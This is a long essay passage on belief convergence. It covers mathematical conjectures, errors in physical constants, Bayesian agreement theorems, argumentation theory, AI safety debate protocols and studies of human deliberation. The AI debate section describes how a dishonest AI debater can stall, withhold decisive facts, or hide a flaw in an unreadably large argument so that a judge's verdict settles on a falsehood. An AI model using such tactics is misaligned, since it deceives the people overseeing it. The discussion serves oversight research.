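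Suppose, with invented numbers, that mathematicians firmly believe 1,000 conjectures, of which 50 are false. They settle 330 of them, with 300 proofs and 30 disproofs. Popular books cover all 30 disproofs but only 60 of the proofs. A reader of those books would conclude that a third of firm beliefs fail, but only 9% of the settled conjectures and 5% of all 1,000 are false.

Even the 9% could be too high or too low. One short formula can refute a conjecture that would have needed a new theory to prove, so disproofs may come sooner than proofs. But if everyone is trying to prove a conjecture, as with unit distances, its disproof may come very late.

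Some of these beliefs were also less firm than the stories suggest. Specialists doubted the Mertens conjecture for decades, and Euler's conjecture was based on little more than analogy. Of the older cases, Kempe's proof is the clearest example of experts treating a question as closed, and the theorem he claimed to prove turned out to be true.

The belief that the Riemann hypothesis is true seems to have held. On November 20, 2026, 167 years after Riemann proposed it, Alpöge released a proof that he had developed with Claude. A day later, two organisations that maintain Lean and its library said in a joint statement, quoted in Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale*, that they had "full confidence" in the 17 million lines of code. Mathematicians have had little time to study the argument itself. Littlewood, who had shown how badly the tables of primes misled people, wrote in 1962 that he believed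 the hypothesis was false. If the proof stands, he was too suspicious in this case.

Nobody has a defensible figure for the share of firmly believed conjectures that are false. Getting one would require a list of conjectures drawn up in advance, with experts' probabilities for each. AI systems that work through whole lists of open problems could help, as long as their owners also publish the failures. Melanie Matchett Wood makes a related point in the unit distance paper, that one success doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

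### Constants that moved

Measurements of physical constants come with stated uncertainties, so it is easier to tell when one was wrong. The physicist Raymond Birge began compiling recommended values in 1929. *Assessing accuracy in measurement* (Grégis, 2018) describes the dilemma in this work as a choice between safety and precision, since a wide margin is more likely to contain the true value but a narrow one is more useful.

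Birge's recommended speed of light in 1929 was 299,796 km/s, give or take 4. In 1941 he lowered it to 299,776, again give or take 4. The modern value, 299,792.458, is just inside the 1929 range but differs from the 1941 value by about four times the stated margin. Physicists kept the less accurate value until new methods brought the figure back up around 1950.

In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) looked at the history of several constants and found that the reported uncertainties were consistently too small, for both individual measurements and recommended values. They compared this to the overconfidence psychologists find when people estimate unknown quantities.

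*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016), the largest study of this kind, covers 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. Bailey divided the difference between pairs of measurements of the same quantity by their combined standard uncertainty. If researchers judged their errors correctly and the errors followed a bell curve, this ratio would exceed 5 less than once in a million pairs.

| Share of pairs that differ by more than | 2 uncertainties | 3 | 5 | 10 |
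|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical constants | 22% | 14% | 7.8% | 2.9% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Medicine | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 23% | 12% | 4.2% |
| Bell curve | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% | practically 0% |

The row for constants covers only seven quantities, and Newton's gravitational constant, which is notoriously hard to measure, accounts for part of the excess. Still, covering 95% of the differences would take a margin of 7.2 standard uncertainties, when about 2 should be enough. The 7.8% figure describes disagreements between pairs of measurements from any period, not the share of accepted values that were later overturned. But these disagreements do show that a quoted error is often a poor measure of how far a value could move.

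Repeating a measurement doesn't necessarily reveal its errors. Youden (1961), in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, explains that laboratories often based their error estimates on repeated observations under carefully controlled conditions. If those conditions cause an error, it affects every observation. Bailey's best example comes from the LEP particle collider near Geneva, where for five years nobody suspected that passing trains were affecting measurements of the Z boson's mass. Current was leaking from the railway line and altering the magnets.

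Selection bias matters here too. The Particle Data Group, which publishes the standard tables of particle properties, includes plots of how some of its recommended values have changed since the 1960s. People reproduce the few plots in which a value jumps by many times its stated error. But the group notes that most of its plots are rather dull, with values becoming more precise while staying close to the first figure.

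The Particle Data Group's recommended value for the lifetime of a free neutron was 885.7 seconds, give or take 0.8, when a 2005 experiment measured 878.5 with a similar error. The group at first left this result out of its average because it disagreed so badly with the others. After further experiments, the average has fallen to about 878.4. Even that may not be final, because experiments that use a beam of neutrons still give a lifetime nearly ten seconds longer than those that store neutrons in a container.

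### Do physicists follow the accepted value?

In a 1974 speech, Richard Feynman suggested a reason why wrong values last. Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge was slightly too low because he had used the wrong value for the viscosity of air. Feynman said, without giving figures, that later results rose only gradually because people looked harder for mistakes when their number was well above Millikan's than when it was close to his.

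This can happen even when the experimenters are honest. Most first attempts at a difficult measurement contain several errors, some pushing the result up and others down. If the result is far above the accepted value, the experimenters look for errors until they have removed enough of those that pushed it up. If it is close, they publish it with all the errors included. The published results then cluster around the accepted value whether or not it is right, and so appear to confirm it.

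Physicists measuring the speed of light seem to have been influenced by one another's results. Five measurements published between 1928 and 1941 all fell between 299,768 and 299,778 km/s. Most had stated uncertainties of about 10 km/s, so they agreed somewhat more closely than expected, and all were at least 14 km/s too low. But four of the five used the same kind of electronic shutter to chop up the light, and a flaw in that method could have produced the same cluster even if the physicists had worked independently.

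Bailey found the same ambiguity on a larger scale. In physics, two measurements are more likely to agree if they were published close together in time. This could be because experimenters were influenced by the latest value, or because experimenters working at the same time tend to use similar methods, and Bailey acknowledges that either explanation could be right. The medical data show no such pattern.

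In the comparisons between laboratories, several laboratories measure the same sample without knowing the expected answer or one another's results. Their results still disagree by more than 5 uncertainties in 12% of pairs, the worst record in the table, so people evidently underestimate their errors even when they have no accepted value to follow. Part of the difference from particle physics may come from the subject matter, since many of these studies involve difficult chemical analysis, and the most experienced national laboratories do far better when they compare physical standards such as length and mass.

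Pressure to agree with earlier results can also do some good. Bailey mentions early claims that neutrinos had travelled faster than light, which disappeared before publication because the result was so surprising that people kept checking it. But unsurprising results get checked less. To counter this, many particle physicists now add a secret number to their data and remove it only when the analysis is finished, so that they can't tell while looking for errors whether they are close to the accepted value. This keeps them from following one another's results, but it doesn't protect them from an error they all share.

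## Do debaters who exchange arguments come to agree, and do longer debates settle the verdict?

Particle physicists hide their results from themselves because agreement is weak evidence if people have been copying one another. Two ideal Bayesians with the same prior wouldn't need this precaution, because each would know exactly how much to learn from the other's opinion. If they kept comparing opinions, they would end up agreeing.

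### Why two Bayesians can't agree to disagree

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people with the same prior must have equal posteriors for an event if those posteriors are common knowledge. Something is *common knowledge* if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that Ann's probability for an event is a and Bob's is b. Ann's probability is a in every situation that their common knowledge leaves open, so its average over those situations, weighted by the prior, is also a. Bob's average is b for the same reason. Both averages equal the prior probability of the event given that one of those situations holds, so a = b.

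Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. In Aumann's example, there are four equally likely cases, and the answer is "yes" in cases 1 and 4. Ann learns whether the case is one of the first two or one of the last two. Bob learns only whether it is case 4. The actual case is 1, so Ann's probability of "yes" is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3. Each can work out the other's probability, but Bob doesn't know that Ann knows his. He can't rule out case 3, and in that case Ann wouldn't know his probability because she couldn't tell whether the case was 3 or 4.

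They can fix this by talking, even though each only says a number the other already knew. Bob says 1/3, which publicly rules out case 4. Ann then says 1/2. She would now have said 0 in case 3, so Bob rules out case 3 too and moves to 1/2.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that such an exchange always ends in agreement after finitely many steps if each person could have learned only finitely many different things. After each announcement, the listener either rules out something the speaker might have learned or learns nothing. Because there are finitely many possibilities to rule out, both people's announcements eventually stop being informative. Their probabilities are then common knowledge and must be equal.

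### A dialogue that seems to be over

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis constructed examples in which two people repeat the same conflicting probabilities for any chosen number of steps and then suddenly agree. *Rational Dialogs* (Polemarchakis 2016) gives an even more misleading example, in which two people seem to agree from the start. One of the sixteen cells in this table is the true one, and all are equally likely. Ann knows its row and Bob knows its column. Each cell shows the probability that someone who knew both would give to "yes".

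| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Ann's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3/4 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 1/8 | 11/24 | 11/24 | 11/24 | 3/8 |
| Row 4 | 1/8 | 11/24 | 11/24 | 11/24 | 3/8 |
| Bob's average | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | |

Ann and Bob are in the top left cell. Bob speaks first and says 1/4, as he would in any column. Ann also says 1/4. An observer who left at this point would report that they agreed. But Ann says 1/4 only in row 1, so Bob now knows the cell and says 3/4, and Ann then does too. Polemarchakis's method can extend the dialogue so that they repeat 1/4 any number of times before moving to 3/4. Their agreement on 1/4 is false convergence, even though both reason perfectly.

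He also proved that two Bayesians with a common prior could produce any finite list of announcements, as long as the last two are equal and nobody says 0 or 1 before the end. A transcript that ends in agreement is therefore very weak evidence that the speakers reasoned well.

An endless transcript can reveal more. *Monologues, dialogues, and common priors* (Di Tillio, Lehrer and Samet, 2022) gives a test that uses only what two people said. If there is a way to pick one of their two probabilities at each stage that gives a sequence no single learner could have produced, they don't share a prior. For instance, if Ann says 0.7 forever and Bob says 0.3 forever, alternating between them gives a belief that never settles.

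### Agreement that leaves the answer out

People can also agree permanently on an estimate that doesn't use what they know. Suppose Ann and Bob each see how a different fair coin landed and want to know whether the two coins match. Whatever they see, both put the probability of a match at 1/2, so neither learns anything from the other's estimate. If they told each other how their coins landed, they would know the answer immediately.

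The order of speaking can also matter. In another of Polemarchakis's examples, with one free value filled in, the true cell is again the top left, so the answer is certainly "yes".

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

If Ann speaks first, she says 1/3. She would have said 1/2 in row 2, so Bob can tell which row it is and says 1. If Bob speaks first, he says 1/2, which rules out only column 3. Ann would then say 1/2 in either row, so Bob learns nothing from her answer and they stay at 1/2 forever.

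According to Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, such cases are rare. If the numbers in the table were random, different information would almost always lead to a different probability, so one exact announcement would reveal everything the speaker knew. But a rounded announcement, such as "about a quarter", could come from many different pieces of information, so rounding makes uninformative agreement much more common than the theorem suggests.

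*False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong, 2022) gives a condition that rules out false consensus. If what each person knows is independent of what the others know once the answer is fixed, then whenever their beliefs are similar, those beliefs already combine what everyone knows. The coins violate this condition, because if the answer is "they match", Ann's coin determines Bob's.

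### How much talk does agreement take?

Aaronson showed in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) that two Bayesians with a common prior need to exchange only on the order of 1/(δε²) messages to agree within ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. This bound doesn't depend on how much they know, so the amount they know isn't what would keep them from agreeing within their lifetimes.

The budget that limited a lone Bayesian's movement explains why. Let a be the number Ann announces and b be Bob's probability after hearing it. Averaged over all the situations in which Ann would announce a, Bob's new probability is also a. It follows that

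E[(b − a)²] = E(b²) − E(a²).

Every gap between one announcement and the next increases the average square of the announced probability. For a yes/no question with a prior of p, that average starts at p² or more and can't exceed p, so all the gaps together can add at most p(1 − p), which is never more than 1/4. If the next announcement has at least a δ chance of differing from the last by more than ε, it adds at least δε² to the average. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that can happen at most 500 times, however long the conversation lasts.

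Aaronson points out that this is very unlike human conversation. Suppose Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5% and Ann says 90%. People would expect Bob to move up a little out of politeness. But if Bob is Bayesian, his new estimate, averaged over the situations in which Ann would say 90%, is 90%.

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) shows that people can quickly agree about many quantities at once, even if they tell each other only which action they would take. But *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) finds that people who talk until they name the same best action may have to exchange arbitrarily many bits, even on problems that need little communication. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) proves that if each person approximately knows the other's probability in the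 limit, their limiting probabilities are approximately equal.

### What if they start from different places?

All of this depends on the common prior. If Ann and Bob start with different priors and neither has any private information, they learn nothing from each other's announcements and never agree.

Aumann acknowledged that his theorem could count as evidence against common priors, since people who respect each other's opinions often disagree. But he thought this evidence inconclusive, because such people may still suspect each other of systematic bias. Aaronson asks where a difference in priors could come from. If Ann blames Bob's schooling, they can start from their beliefs before he went to school and treat what he learned there as information. If they keep going back, the only difference left is something like their genes, and it is hard to see why Ann should trust an opinion she holds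 only because of her genes.

Agreement also takes more than a common prior. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies four assumptions that Aumann's proof uses but his theorem doesn't state. Two of them are that it is common knowledge which prior the two people share, and that it is common knowledge that both update by conditioning on it. Two people who have the same prior but aren't sure of it can keep disagreeing. Conversely, Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, derive an agreement theorem without assuming a common prior. They start instead from a family of conditional probabilities that fit together by a chain rule.

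In a static world, two debaters differ mostly in which considerations they have thought of. The theorem can treat these considerations as private information only if both debaters assigned the same probabilities in advance to every argument that either might think of, and nobody has done this. Even logical inductors that see the same theorems in the same order can settle on different probabilities for a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor disprove.

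Limited computing power is also a problem. Aaronson describes how two people could imitate ideal Bayesians by drawing random samples from the situations they consider possible. The time this takes doesn't depend on how much they know, but it grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶). For agreement within ε = 0.1, 1/ε⁶ alone is a million, so he calls the procedure impractical. He also notes that agreement by itself is easy, since two people who ignored all their evidence and said 1/2 would agree without communicating.

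### Arguments that rule positions out

People in real debates give reasons as well as probabilities. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (Handfield, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) uses a framework from the philosopher Gregor Betz in which an argument permanently removes positions. A position is a set of opinions about which of the propositions under debate are true. The argument "p, therefore q" removes every position on which p is true and q is false. If an argument removes a debater's position, she moves to a remaining one that changes as few of her opinions as possible.

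In this invented debate, p and q are both false, and Ann starts out right about one of them.

| Argument | Ann's position afterwards | Correct opinions |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | p true, q false | 1 |
| "p, therefore q" | p true, q true | 0 |
| "q, therefore not p" | p false, q true | 1 |
| "not p, therefore not q" | p false, q false | 2 |

The first argument doesn't rule out the true position, but it moves her further from it, because it shows only that her own position is wrong, not which of the others is right. After the third argument, only one position is left and the debate ends.

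Every such debate has to end. With n propositions there are 2ⁿ positions, and each argument that has any effect removes at least one, so at most 2ⁿ − 1 arguments can have an effect. This limit is seven for three propositions and more than a million for twenty. If nobody makes a mistake, the debate ends either with everyone reaching the truth or in deadlock, where several positions remain but neither debater's strategy provides another argument, so the debaters can disagree forever.

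Handfield and colleagues also let debaters accept some bad arguments, which can permanently eliminate the true position in their model. To use an invented figure, if each accepted argument has an independent 5% chance of eliminating the truth, the truth has about a 70% chance of surviving seven of them. Debaters who keep arguing until only one position is left do best when nobody makes mistakes, but when people do, less argumentative pairs do better in long debates because they tend to stop before eliminating the truth. In this model, extra rounds make a debate more likely to settle but may make it less likely to settle on the truth.

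The debaters also dislike changing their minds. If they care little enough about the truth, both refuse to debate. But at some levels of concern for the truth, caring more makes their beliefs less accurate, because of how each adapts to the other's strategy.

*Deliberation and epistemic democracy* (Ding and Pivato, 2021) studies groups whose members reveal evidence instead of refuting positions. A member reveals a piece of evidence only when she disagrees with the current majority. The group has finitely many pieces, so the deliberation also has to end, but the result can depend on whether members take turns.

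Suppose, in an invented example that fits the model, that five people each hold two pieces of evidence for "yes", four people each hold one piece for "no", and a tenth person has none. All the pieces are equally strong. The majority says "yes", so the four dissenters reveal their evidence at once. Each of the first five now sees two pieces for "yes" and four for "no", and switches. Everyone now says "no", so the debate ends, although the group holds ten pieces for "yes" and only four for "no".

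Ding and Pivato prove that, under conditions this example meets, if only one dissenter speaks in each round, the group always reaches the verdict it would have reached by revealing everything. The people in their model don't draw conclusions from one another's votes, whereas Aumann's Bayesians would have drawn conclusions from the five initial "yes" votes.

### Arguments that defeat other arguments

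Handfield and colleagues leave out defeasible arguments, which are good reasons until something defeats them. Suppose one argument is that the defendant was there because a witness saw him. A second argument, that the witness is short-sighted, defeats the first, but a third, that she was wearing her glasses, restores it. Elimination cannot describe this, because the second argument removed the first only temporarily.

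The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published the standard theory of such disputes in 1995. It represents only which arguments attack which others. An argument is acceptable if nothing attacks it, or if acceptable arguments attack all its attackers. In a chain where each argument attacks the one before, the last is acceptable, the one before it isn't, and so on back to the start. The first is therefore acceptable only if the chain has an odd number of arguments, so the verdict on it flips with each argument added. If the chain never ends, there is no last argument to work back from, and the cautious version of Dung's theory leaves every argument undecided. Bolder versions allow accepting either all the odd-numbered arguments or all the even-numbered ones.

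The flips shrink if rebuttals are only partly successful. Suppose each rebuttal removes 80% of the force it would remove if it were unanswered and perfect. With no rebuttal, the first argument has a force of 1. With one, it has 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. With two, the first rebuttal itself has only 0.2 of its force left, so the first argument is back up to 1 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.84. Continuing in this way gives

1, 0.2, 0.84, 0.33, 0.74, 0.41, 0.67, …

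which approaches 1/1.8, or about 0.56.

More generally, let rₙ be the share of force that the nth rebuttal removes when nobody answers it. The force of the first argument is then

1 − r₁ + r₁r₂ − r₁r₂r₃ + …,

with one more term for each rebuttal. The verdict settles exactly when the product r₁r₂…rₙ shrinks to zero as n grows. Any constant share below 1 is enough. So are shares of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, although the rebuttals get closer and closer to perfect. The nth one changes the verdict by 1/(n + 1), and the force approaches 0.69. But if the shares are 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, the product never falls below a half, and the verdict swings by more than that forever.

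The terms never grow, which limits how a single chain can mislead. Once a rebuttal has moved the verdict by only 0.01, no later one in the same chain can move it by more. A large late reversal must come either from outside the chain, such as from a new objection to an early argument, or after a long wait between rounds, like the eleven years that Kempe's proof stood before Heawood answered it.

Settling in this way depends little on the truth. If every rebuttal removes 80%, the first argument ends up at 0.56 whether it is right or wrong.

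### Two debaters before a judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using debate to train AI systems on questions that people can't easily judge. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) describes the method as two systems giving answers and then arguing before a human judge, who rewards the more convincing one. The hope is that a liar loses because the opponent can point out the lie.

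The 2018 proposal included a result from complexity theory. A judge with limited time who reads one side's proof can settle questions in NP, which are those whose "yes" answers have a short proof that is quick to check. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, which are those a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, though it might need an enormous amount of time.

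In a board game, a proof that White can force a win within forty moves might have to cover a good reply to every possible defence, which is far too many lines to read. But if two perfect players play the game once, the judge only has to see who won. Debate helps in the same way. It shows the judge one line out of the whole tree, and perfect play ensures that the outcome of that line is the right answer.

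The verdict then settles on the truth at a known time, because rounds after the last move change nothing. But this depends on two strong assumptions. The debate must be long enough to finish, and larger questions need more rounds. Each debater must also find the best move every time, which may take far more computation than any real system has. If the debaters play imperfectly, the better player may win even when defending the wrong answer.

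Kovařík and Carey examine what happens when a debate is too short. In their simplest model, the answer to a question depends on certain features of the world, and debaters take turns revealing features. The judge updates perfectly on what they reveal but ignores why they chose to reveal it. If the answer depends on no more features than each debater has turns, an honest debater can reveal all of them herself, and the judge reaches the correct verdict. If it depends on even one more feature, the verdict can be as wrong as possible.

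The table shows the judge's belief in "yes" on three questions of the kind they use, as debaters reveal ten features one at a time. All the features turn out to be 1.

| Features revealed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are all ten 1? (0 and 1 equally likely) | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Is the number of 1s odd? (0 and 1 equally likely) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
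| Is the number of 1s odd? (each is 1 with a chance of 0.001) | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.002 | 0.999 | 0 |

On the first question, the judge favours the wrong answer for most of the debate, so a dishonest debater only has to avoid revealing anything useful until time runs out. On the second, nine rounds of true and relevant facts have no effect. On the third, the judge is almost certain after every round but changes sides each time, because she never expects another 1. An ideal Bayesian expects her beliefs to swing this much only rarely, and this judge would have given ten 1s in a row a probability of 10⁻³⁰.

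In the third case, whoever speaks last wins. Kovařík and Carey therefore suggest swapping the order of the speakers as a test. If the swap makes a large difference to the result, the debate probably isn't tracking the truth. Passing the test doesn't prove that the debate succeeded, because on the first question the order hardly matters until near the end.

A dishonest debater can also stall by raising a problem that would be fatal if unanswered, knowing that her opponent needs several rounds to answer it. Adding rounds helps only if she runs out of such problems before her opponent runs out of time.

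The prospects for settling the verdict are much better when each argument is independent evidence. The judge's odds are the prior odds multiplied by one factor per argument, and each side does best by choosing its strongest arguments. If debaters present their arguments from strongest to weakest, the judge can tell when further rounds won't matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds are 100 to 1 for "yes", the latest argument for "no" halved them, and the "no" side has five arguments left. None of these can be stronger than the last, so the odds can't fall below 100/32, or about 3 to 1. This is one of the few cases in which a judge can know that a verdict is safe before the debate ends. It requires a limit on the number of arguments. In an endless debate, the total strength of the remaining arguments would have to be finite.

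### An argument too big to check

Real arguments depend on one another, so debaters have to find the step that matters. *Writeup* describes rules that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues developed at OpenAI in 2019. Each debater breaks her case into a few claims, the other objects to some of them, and the next round is about one disputed objection. After a set number of rounds, the judge decides the whole debate on the narrow claim that is left. A debater can also cross-examine copies of her opponent that can't communicate with one another, which makes it hard for a dishonest opponent to keep changing what her claims mean. In theory, cross-examination expands the class of problems that debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which is believed to be larger.

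This works if the honest debater knows where the flaw is. Barnes and colleagues realised that a dishonest debater could present an argument so large that neither side knew where its flaw was, which Barnes and Christiano called the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false, and therefore that some step is wrong, but if she can't point to that step, the rules treat the argument as sound.

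Suppose a dishonest argument has 1,024 steps, one of them false, and each round of debate narrows the argument to one half. If the honest debater has to guess which half contains the flaw each time, her chance of reaching it in ten rounds is 1 in 1,024. Twenty rounds would let the dishonest debater use more than a million steps, reducing the honest debater's chance to less than one in a million. The longer debate would still end in a verdict, but the verdict would be no more likely to be right. The judge can't solve the problem by rejecting all large arguments, because some true claims can't be proved with small ones.

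In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate as a way around this. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability instead of having to find the false one. The prover then challenges these estimates, and the debate continues on one of the smaller claims. An honest estimator who can't find the flaw can still do well by giving probabilities that the prover can't show to be too high or too low. Under certain assumptions, the honest side needs only about as much computing power as its opponent.

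The key assumption is stability, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't greatly change the conclusion. The argument with 1,024 steps is far from stable. If every step has to hold, and each independently holds with a probability of 0.999, the whole argument holds with a probability of 0.36. Lowering each step to 0.995 reduces that to 0.006, and few people could tell which estimate was right. An argument with several independent lines of support is much more stable, because the conclusion can still hold if one of them fails. The protocol's guarantee therefore doesn't cover a true claim whose only known argument is a long chain in which every step has to hold.

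## What do measured debates among people and language models show?

The theory of debate mostly assumes reasoners who update perfectly or debaters who always find the best move, though real people and language models do neither. Researchers have measured how participants' beliefs change during deliberation, but most of the studies test whether participants come to agree. Fewer test whether they are right, and hardly any can show whether their beliefs stop changing.

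### Four minutes of thought

*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) comes closest to measuring a belief trajectory. The researchers asked volunteers how likely various statements were to be true. Some statements compared quantities, for example that a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. The volunteers could not look anything up, so this was a static world. They had 15 seconds to give a first answer, another minute to revise it and three more minutes to revise it again. The study collected 18,577 judgments on these questions from 619 people.

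Many first answers were 50%, and people then became more confident in one direction or the other. Those who started out confident were less likely to change their answers. Final answers were more accurate on average than first answers, but by less than the researchers had hoped. The researchers say their data have serious limitations. Half the volunteers answered five questions or fewer, and anyone could stop early, so some "slow" answers took only a few seconds.

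Their results also allow a rough check on whether people's confidence grew faster than their knowledge. If people are well calibrated, a share p of the statements they rate at p are true, and their average squared error on those statements is

p(1 − p) = 0.25 − (p − 0.5)².

Someone who always says 50% has an average squared error of 0.25. If people are calibrated, the average squared distance of their answers from 50% should equal the amount by which their error falls below 0.25. On the quantity questions, the final answers had an average squared error of 0.216, a reduction of only 0.034. Their average squared distance from 50% was 0.138, about four times what that reduction justified. People would have done better on average by moving every answer about two fifths of the way back to 50%.

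Evans and colleagues also asked people to judge claims by American politicians, allowing them up to eight minutes and a search engine. Their final answers were almost as far from 50%, with an average squared distance of 0.137, but the error was 0.242, barely better than answering 50% every time. A confident answer after a few minutes of thought or research was therefore weak evidence that the answer was correct.

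### Does discussion bring opinions together?

In a deliberative poll, people answer a survey, read balanced briefing material, discuss the issues in small groups, put questions to experts and answer the survey again. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) analysed two large online polls run in collaboration with Meta. The 2022 poll was about safety in virtual worlds and had 6,342 participants in 32 countries. The 2023 poll was about generative AI and had 1,529 participants in four countries. Control groups of 6,101 and 1,094 people answered the same surveys without briefing or discussion. All answers were on a scale from 0 to 10.

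| | 2022, discussion | 2022, control | 2023, discussion | 2023, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on which opinions spread out | 28 of 71 | 2 of 71 | 4 of 44 | 1 of 44 |
| Median change in variance | −4.0% | −6.8% | −9.3% | −5.8% |
| Pairs of people who changed order | 38% | 35% | 34% | 31% |

The control groups moved closer together on almost every question without hearing any arguments. Without control groups, similar convergence among the people who took part in discussions would have been mistaken for an effect of discussion. In 2022, people who discussed the issues converged slightly less than people who only answered the questions twice, and in 2023 slightly more. Goyal and colleagues also cite a review of eighty earlier papers, about half of which found that deliberation increased polarization and half that it reduced it.

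The last row of the table shows how often two people switched places, so that the one who had favoured a proposal more came to favour it less than the other. These figures are converted from the paper's rank correlations, which break ties at random. The researchers argue that this reordering shows real reconsideration, because a group that was merely drifting towards its average would keep the same order. Discussion increased reordering on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of 44 in 2023, but the increase was only two or three pairs in every hundred. About a third of the pairs changed order even in the control groups, presumably because many people had no firm opinion or answered carelessly.

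A third event, held in 2021 with 38 American colleges, provides some evidence about what changes people's opinions. It had 617 participants in 116 small groups. A language model rated each of their 6,232 statements from 0 (opposed to the proposal under discussion) to 2 (supportive). Each extra point in a group's average rating was associated with a 1.6-point rise in its members' opinion of the proposal. Among members who said nothing about the proposal, the rise was about 1.2 points. The association was stronger when speakers gave examples or anecdotes. Whether their points were new made no detectable difference.

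An ideal Bayesian wouldn't be moved by hearing the same point again, so it would be worrying if novelty didn't matter. But the estimate is too imprecise to establish this, and Goyal and colleagues warn against reading much into it. The event also had no control group, and people who had already changed their minds may have spoken accordingly. If the association is causal, though, groups considering the same proposal can move by different amounts depending on who is present. One group's agreement would then be weak evidence of what another group would decide.

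### Arguing for a side chosen at random

Discussion might work better if the participants were skilled at arguing and the questions had definite answers. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) studied 473 people at four international debating competitions. The organisers announced a motion, randomly assigned each team to argue for or against it, and gave everyone 15 minutes to prepare without research. The debate then lasted about an hour.

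Before and after each debate, the researchers asked the debaters how likely it was that certain factual statements were true. Each statement, if true, would help one side's case. For a motion regretting free movement within the European Union, one statement was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK. The debaters could win money for accurate answers. The statements differed before and after the debate, so the debaters couldn't repeat their earlier answers to seem consistent.

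Before the debaters knew which side they would argue, the two sides did not differ. After 15 minutes of preparation, they were 7.2 percentage points apart, with each side more inclined to believe the facts that suited it. After the debate, the gap was 5.1 points. The data are compatible with anything from a narrowing of about 6 points to a widening of about 2, but an hour of open argument did not eliminate the disagreement that had appeared during preparation. The following day, the effect was still about 80% as large as just after the debates.

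The debaters had paid some attention to their opponents. At the two competitions held online, the average number of arguments they could list for the other side rose from 2.8 before the debate to 3.5 after it. Their political disagreements also shrank. Debaters were more inclined to believe facts that suited a motion if it matched their own politics, but this gap fell from 4.6 points before the debates to 1.4 points afterwards. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that debaters lost some of their political bias because many were arguing against their own politics, whereas every speech reinforced the side they had been given.

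Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros had no clear effect on the gap in factual beliefs. The gap was less than half as large among more experienced debaters as among the others.

Neither the debaters nor the judges knew the facts very well. Under the scoring rule, someone who answered 50% to every question would have had a 75% chance of winning the prize. Before the online debates, the debaters' answers gave them about a 65% chance. The expert judges, who had no side to defend, had a 69% chance. So even the judges were overconfident, and having to defend a position made the debaters slightly less accurate.

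### What a predictable drift shows

The debating experiment is also a clean test of the martingale property. A debater who has just been told to defend a motion can predict that in fifteen minutes she will find the facts more favourable to it. Her side was assigned at random, so the assignment is not evidence about the facts, and an ideal Bayesian in her position would expect no change in her belief on average.

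She could spend the whole fifteen minutes looking for arguments on her own side without breaking this rule. She would expect to find a few even for a weak case, so unusually good arguments would raise her belief, only poor ones would lower it, and on average it would not change. The real debaters seem to have counted the arguments they found without fully allowing for their one-sided search. Schwardmann and colleagues found that this search explains part of the effect.

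Before the online debates, the judges predicted that the two sides would be 10.5 points apart in their factual beliefs, and the actual gap was 7.8 points. If judges can foresee this bias, a debater could in principle foresee it too and subtract it from her own belief.

The cause of a drift is sometimes less obvious. Suppose someone gives each of a thousand claims a probability of 0.7, thinks for another hour and ends up at 0.8 on average. She has drifted towards the answers she already favoured. Either she was too cautious at first or the extra hour was biased, and we can't tell which from her beliefs alone. If 800 of the claims turn out to be true, she was too cautious, but if only 700 are, the hour made her more confident without making her better informed.

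The second possibility can easily produce false convergence, because her added confidence comes from how she searches and may collapse when someone else searches differently.

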